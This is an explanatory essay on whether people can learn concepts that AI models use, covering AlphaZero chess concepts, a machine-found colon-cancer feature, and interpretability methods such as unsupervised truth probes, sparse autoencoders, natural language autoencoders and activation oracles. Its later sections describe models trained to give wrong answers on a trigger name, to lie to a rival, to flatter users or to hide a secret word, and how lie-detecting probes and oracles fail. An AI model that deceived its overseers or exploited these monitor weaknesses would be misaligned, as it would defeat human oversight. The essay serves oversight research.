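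One puzzle illustrates what the players were trying to learn. A grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a Black pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. By the usual count this trades nine points for six, and the sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The number of puzzles the grandmaster solved on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

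Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept. They used a graph to relate the concept to the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they still had no definition of it. The grandmaster may therefore have learned a skill without having a word for it. This is enough to win chess games, but an overseer often has to explain to others why an output is unacceptable.

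### A feature of colon cancer

Pathologists have learned a named concept from a model. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope images of tumours to predict deaths from colorectal cancer. It predicted five-year survival with an AUC of about 0.70. Standard clinical facts, such as how far the tumour had grown and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores.

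To find out what explained the rest, the researchers cut the images into small patches and used a second network, which measures how similar two images look, to group the patches into 200 clusters. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's images explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores. Because the clusters came from the second network, they are visual categories that correlate with the survival network's output, not features of that network.

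Patches from one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest cluster averaged 0.97. Pathologists who looked at these patches saw small groups of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, and the researchers named this the tumour adipose feature. The amount of the feature alone predicted survival nearly as well as the full network, with an AUC of 0.66 in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

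The feature was easy to recognise. In a test on 200 patches, two pathologists identified it with 87% and 90.5% accuracy. Three people who were not anatomic pathologists scored between 90% and 95.5%, so years of experience with tissue did not seem to help. But recognising a feature in a selected patch is easier than finding it on a whole slide.

In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether two pathologists could learn to score a machine-learned feature on slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Italy (*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*). The pathologists studied example patches, practised together on local cases, and then scored every slide independently through an ordinary microscope. They classed the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They chose the same class in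 72% of cases and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%, a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is lower for some signs that pathologists already use.

Patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no visible difference. The main analysis, planned in advance, combined "several places" with "widespread" and gave a weaker ratio of 1.55. For deaths from the cancer itself, of which there were only 36, the result of that analysis was not statistically significant.

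This is better evidence of learning than the chess study because the pathologists' scores predicted patient outcomes, not just a model's output. But it comes from one hospital and two pathologists who had practised together.

### Did the pathologists learn the same concept?

An expert who studies a model's examples may learn a near neighbour of its concept, meaning one that gives the same answers on most cases but not on all of them. The test puzzles in the chess study could not have detected this. Suppose a player learned a related idea that leads to AlphaZero's move in 70% of a concept's puzzles. The chance of solving at least two puzzles out of four would then be

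$$1 - 0.3^4 - 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 92\% ,$$

so the player would almost certainly seem to have learned something, and nobody could tell that it was a different idea.

Other pathologists had noticed a pattern similar to the tumour adipose feature during routine diagnosis and described it in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*. SARIFA requires tumour cells to touch the fat directly, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them, whereas the machine's feature only requires them to be close. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) found SARIFA in 67% of 175 published patches with the machine's feature and in none of 125 patches without it. Among the patches that had the machine's feature but not SARIFA, some had tissue between the tumour and the fat, and a few showed nerve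 tissue or inflammatory cells that only looked like cancer.

Among 138 tumours without SARIFA, about a third still had the machine's feature, and the patients with those tumours did not have significantly worse outcomes. Direct contact could therefore be the part that predicts death, although with so few cases a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Teaching by example can also shift a concept towards its clearest cases. All 25 of the patches nearest the centre of the machine's cluster showed SARIFA, compared with 16 of 25 chosen at random. Reitsam and colleagues examined ten illustrations from the Italian study and found SARIFA in nine. The two Italian pathologists also studied patches from the original work, so it is unclear how much these illustrations influenced them. Still, they may have learned something closer to SARIFA than to the cluster. That might improve survival prediction,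 but it would give an overseer the wrong idea of what the model responds to.

### New words for model concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for this purpose, because existing words keep their old meanings. They think a good new word is general enough to be useful in many situations but specific enough to be precise. They want people to use such words both to refer to a model's concepts and to teach the model human concepts.

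In their experiments, the researchers added invented words to a language model, which converts every word, or piece of a word, into a vector before processing it. For each new word, they added a vector and trained only that vector until prompts containing the word produced responses with the desired property. One new word let them control the length of the model's responses. Another made the model's responses to the same prompt more varied.

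These results show that a single new word can change a model's behaviour, but in both cases people taught the model a word for a concept they already had, length or variety. Overseers mostly need words that help people learn something about the model.

A 2025 follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, comes a little closer. Hewitt and his collaborators trained new words for properties such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model to say what each word meant. They tested a definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model's responses still had the property. Some definitions passed, but the researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the property but affect the model in much the same way. A definition can therefore produce the property in the model's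 responses and still mislead a reader. To find out whether people understand a definition, researchers would have to ask them to predict the model's responses from it.

### Repairing a misunderstanding

People usually sort out differences in meaning through conversation. In *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025), a client asks for a poster to be made more appealing to a five-year-old. The client imagines bold shapes and little text, but an AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are reasonable readings of the request. If the client replies that the poster is now "too childish", that doesn't specify whether the problem is the colours, the lettering or the pictures, so the system may change something the client liked.

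Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the two sides discuss the interpretation itself. They describe an interpretation as a "frame", which lists the attributes that matter for the task, the preferred value of each, how the attributes depend on one another, any constraints, and the priorities among them. Comparing frames shows where the two sides differ. In the poster example, the client's frame includes the amount of text and the system's does not. The client can then add the missing attribute, change a value or suggest a different comparison, such as a display in a children's museum. A series of such moves is an alignment game.

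The same analysis applies to "enlarged heart", which means slightly different things to the radiologist and the model. But the radiologist could discover the difference through an alignment game only if the system's stated frame matched what its network computes. Subramonyam and colleagues explicitly do not assume this. For an AI system, the frame is a working description of how it interprets the task, and may not reflect its internal state. The method therefore suits requests where the user can check the result and object. It offers less protection when a system describes the radiologist's concept correctly but uses a different one.

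### Concepts that nobody can teach

Selecting concepts for teachability may remove those furthest from human thinking. In the chess study, the filter removed nearly all the candidates before any grandmaster saw them. It is hard to know what was lost, though many candidates were probably noise or applied to only one position. The student was an earlier AlphaZero, so the filter did not directly favour ideas that suit human minds. But it did favour ideas that can be learned from a few examples, and the search had already been restricted to concepts that lie along a single, fairly simple direction.

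This is sensible for a chess coach, who only needs a few ideas that help. An overseer has to worry about everything that affects the model's output, including concepts nobody can learn. If a model relied on 100 concepts and experts mastered the 17 easiest, they would understand it better, but the other 83 could still cause a failure. A list of the concepts experts have learned doesn't show how many remain. Developers could at least estimate how much of the model's behaviour the learned concepts explain. Wulczyn and colleagues made this kind of estimate when they found that their 200 clusters left 20% to 27% of the variation in risk scores unexplained.

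### The missing answer key

Chess also makes it easy to grade the experts. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that a grandmaster who starts choosing the same moves is almost certainly playing better. Agreement with AlphaZero's moves therefore measures both whether the player has learned the model's concept and whether the concept is useful.

Researchers can always check whether an expert has learned a model's concept by running the model on new cases and seeing whether the expert predicts its output. In most other fields, checking whether the concept is sound is a separate task that requires an independent measure of the truth. The colon cancer researchers had a slow measure, patient deaths, which they counted up to the end of 2021 for Italian slides dating from 2013 to 2015. For the length of DNA fragments in Alzheimer's disease, the measure was a doctor's diagnosis. When overseers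 judge a complicated plan, as in the SmartVault, they may have no such measure, and the model may be the only source of answers.

The LessWrong post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess work to eliciting latent knowledge, and mentions the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. The search for directions may well scale, since it does not need human labels, but the marking does not scale in the same way because it requires knowing that the model is right.

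Without an independent measure, experts could learn a model's mistakes. Among the ten clusters that best accounted for the colon cancer network's scores, pathologists described one as partly made up of out-of-focus regions, and its patches had some of the lowest risk scores. People could easily learn to recognise blurred patches and predict that the network would rate them as low-risk. They would then share one of the model's concepts, but blur in an image doesn't help predict whether the patient will survive.

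## Human concepts inside language models

Chess networks and tumour classifiers aren't trained on text, so it isn't surprising that some of their concepts are hard to put into words. Language models should be the most likely kind of AI model to share concepts with overseers, because they learn to predict text that people wrote, and doing so requires many of the distinctions people make.

Researchers have used probes to decode many human concepts from language models, but a probe can read a concept that the model doesn't use. Researchers have less often shown that models use these concepts, and results are mixed on whether probes still track the same concepts in new situations.

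### Finding truth without labels

An overseer would especially like to find a model's representation of truth. People can train a probe on true and false statements only where they know the answers, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this representation without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

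The researchers write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's representation of each version. They subtract the average "Yes" representation from all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

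$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the useless answer of 50% for both. Neither term uses the correct answers. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also started some prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the model still represented correct answers that it no longer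 gave.

### The most prominent feature

Many things besides truth satisfy this loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any property $h$ of the questions that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions an animal. If a probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0 .$$

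The probe gets a perfect score while ignoring the answers. The proof does not show that a simple probe can compute $h$ or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, the probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

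Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have similar trouble. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different groups of people believe, and those beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth. A consistency check would therefore not separate a direct translator from a human simulator. But they also give a simpler possible explanation of the Alice result, that the probe detected only whether her word matched the last word of the prompt.

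In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search alongside newer methods. One task was to identify correct solutions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

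They also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe, as real data might be. Only a probe trained on a much easier task, labelled comparisons of numbers, had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a large model but 0.67 on a smaller one. In real use, people could miss such failures, because they would choose an unsupervised method for questions whose answers they cannot check.

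### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that can answer correctly but sometimes don't. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contained "Bob", so they should then label 32 + 45 = 87 as true. Johnston and colleagues later tested anomaly detectors on these models.

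The most demanding test was to train a probe on Alice's easiest questions and apply it to Bob's hardest. An overseer would be in this position if people could label only easy cases in which the model was honest. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an average AUC of 0.53 for the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, so it closed

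$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 76\%$$

of the gap, or 75% before rounding of the AUCs. When the questions did not also get harder, the best method closed 89%. Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions. When it used all the questions, including Bob's, it closed just 15%, although the ability to learn from unlabelled questions was supposed to be its advantage.

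This is encouraging evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers had added the errors at the end, in a way that changes little of the network. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best method closed 69% of the gap, down from 76%, on the models they compared. Probes on later layers also sometimes switched to Bob's answers.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true answer and the expected answer are always opposite with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally prompts might measure either.

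One model, trained by reward, lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally prompts then ranked the rival cases almost perfectly backwards in the final layer, with an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the expected answer. The low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of prompt reached 1.000. However, the prompt stated the bit, so this second probe may simply have read a stored copy of it. Training it also required correct labels for cases in which the model lied, which the SmartVault's overseers do not have.

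Accuracy on honest cases did not show which kind of probe Jayabahu had. For one prompt, two probes were perfect on ally cases but had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on rival cases.

The choice of layer accounts for part of the difference between Jayabahu's final-layer results and Mallen and colleagues' more hopeful ones. In earlier layers of Jayabahu's models, probes trained on ally prompts also worked on rivals, and Mallen and colleagues had chosen the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best one. However, a layer can also be too early. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for simple facts that were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards but got statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10. This problem disappeared only in the middle layers, so the rule of choosing the earliest good layer could easily have picked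 one where the probes failed on negated statements.

### Several kinds of truth

A language model may not represent truth along a single direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and moral judgements. A probe trained on one type usually worked on the others.

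The probes largely failed on flattery. To collect examples, the researchers asked a model science questions, asked again after the user had claimed expertise and stated an answer, and looked for cases in which the model changed its answer to match the user's. Probes trained on the five types detected these cases with an AUC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data together did well, so some direction did separate truth from falsehood in every case, but finding it required examples of flattery. Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make the problem worse. For one large model, the AUC for transfer to flattery fell from 0.74 to 0.62 after that training.

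Ying and colleagues then tested whether a smaller model used these directions. They added each direction to the model's internal activity and measured the change in the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to a factual question to that of a wrong answer. Directions specific to one type of statement raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself. The direction that worked for every type lowered the logarithm by 0.07, a decrease of about 7% in the ratio. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions. Still, the direction most useful to an overseer as a lie detector did not make the model more accurate.

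Mallen and colleagues found a similar difference between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. Two of their methods closed 68% and 69% of the gap on Bob's hardest questions. The second method finds directions by subtracting the average representation of false answers from that of true ones. Altering a model's activity along these directions changed its answers far more than altering it along the first method's directions.

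### Features that split and go missing

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on how many it can have. With more features, a feature for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with two features for words that start with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a person can easily recognise both features.

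Absorption, which makes the "starts with S" feature miss the word "short", is worse. Suppose the autoencoder has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. To represent "short", it could activate both features at strength 1, at a cost of $2\lambda$ under the penalty on activity. Or it could tilt the "short" feature halfway towards "starts with S" and activate only that one. The reconstruction would be just as good, and the cost would be

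$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}\;\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda .$$

Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on some words that start with S. This incentive arises whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a real model. Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to give the word's first letter. After they removed the feature's component in the "starts with S" direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

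A larger autoencoder would not necessarily provide a final list of the model's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They moved features from an autoencoder with 1,536 features into one with 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The larger autoencoder had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, which showed that it was incomplete.

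The features of large autoencoders could also often be split into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a first one. The second one broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given such parts, a language model picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features.

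The same pressure to keep few features active may explain this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two for a blue square. With nine features, it can assign one to each combination and activate only that one. An overseer who searched the nine-feature dictionary for "blue" would find a separate feature for each of the three blue shapes, but none for blue alone.

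Features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that runs shared only 30% of their features in one case with 131,000 features. This variation may matter less than the figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare details of wording, and different runs seem to divide up the same small region of the representation in different ways.

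### Putting a word on a feature

When a feature labelled "deception" activates, an overseer has a reason to look more closely. Deception may still be present when the feature is inactive, because a narrower feature may have activated instead or the dictionary may lack a feature that would detect it.

The usual way of scoring an automatic label may not reveal such gaps. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a model uses the label to predict which words in other texts will activate the feature, and researchers compare its predictions with the feature's actual activity. This catches some errors, but a rare omission such as "short" would hardly change the score.

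Labels can also be far too general. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing directory described a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that description failed to activate the feature, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts spent about two hours each labelling features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Only 45% to 51% of the features were judged to be well explained. Most of the failures came from features with noisy activity, a problem that better wording of the labels alone could not fix.

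A label that fits a feature in English may not fit it in other languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examined features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the meaning. These features failed to activate on Serbian sentences with the same meaning up to four times as often as on reworded English ones. Serbian has two alphabets, and the features failed to activate on sentences in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin letters.

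Karne warns that the fourfold gap may be overstated, because the selection favoured English and Russian. The test also covered only the end of each sentence, so a feature that activated earlier would have counted as a miss. Neither point explains the difference between the two alphabets, since the wording and meaning were the same in both. An auditor who tested a "violent content" feature only in English could therefore miss the same content in Serbian.

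### How models group words

A model can share the overseer's categories and still draw finer distinctions differently. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) treats categories as a compromise between compressing information and preserving meaning. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. This is easier to store but loses the breed and the colour.

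Shani and colleagues found that language models form broad categories much like people's, but capture fine distinctions less well and compress information more aggressively. An overseer would respond differently to a mistake, a guess and a lie, even though all three belong to the broad category of false statements. The researchers describe their measures as a proxy that does not cover everything people do with concepts. Their results show how a model's representations are arranged, but not which distinctions the model uses when it answers a question.

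### Internal states in plain language

The newest methods replace one-word labels with sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. Each consists of two language models. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both begin as copies of the model under study. The first reads an internal state $h$ and writes a short English text about it. The second turns the text back into an internal state $\hat{h}$. The two models initially train on explanations written by another language model, then train together to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$.

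An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal state. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training one on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came just before the state. An overseer can then ask the oracle about states where the answer is unknown.

Developers can test a description by how well the second model rebuilds the state from it. An accurate rebuild shows that the description carries information about the state, but human readers may still misunderstand it. Suppose a state tracks flattering vocabulary, and the first model describes it as "positive sentiment". The second model can learn that this phrase stands for flattering vocabulary and rebuild the state perfectly. A person reading the phrase would expect the state to appear in a blunt but favourable review, but it would be absent. As with learned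 new words, people would have to predict the model's behaviour from the description to show that they understood it.

The method also cannot leave a concept unnamed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the method replaces the learned dictionary with ordinary English. If no English phrase fits one of the model's concepts, the description must still use English, and the nearest familiar phrase will read as smoothly as an accurate one. A poor reconstruction might reveal the problem but would not show which words were wrong.

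Another test is to compare the description's claims with the text the model was reading. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), natural language autoencoders make false claims about that text, and further training does not make these claims less frequent. A reader can catch these errors by checking the text, but a false claim about what the model is planning would be much harder to detect.

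Researchers can check whether a method uncovers hidden knowledge by training a model to hide a fact they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Sparse autoencoders and other tools that read the model's internal activity recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs. Researchers therefore need to compare a description of an internal state with what an overseer could have learned by questioning the model.

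Oracles can give false answers, and they can fail to report concepts that are present. One way to reduce false answers, described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. This removes erratic guesses but not errors the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts. Those concepts can still be present in the internal state, so an oracle that finds no sign of deception may only have lost the ability to report it.
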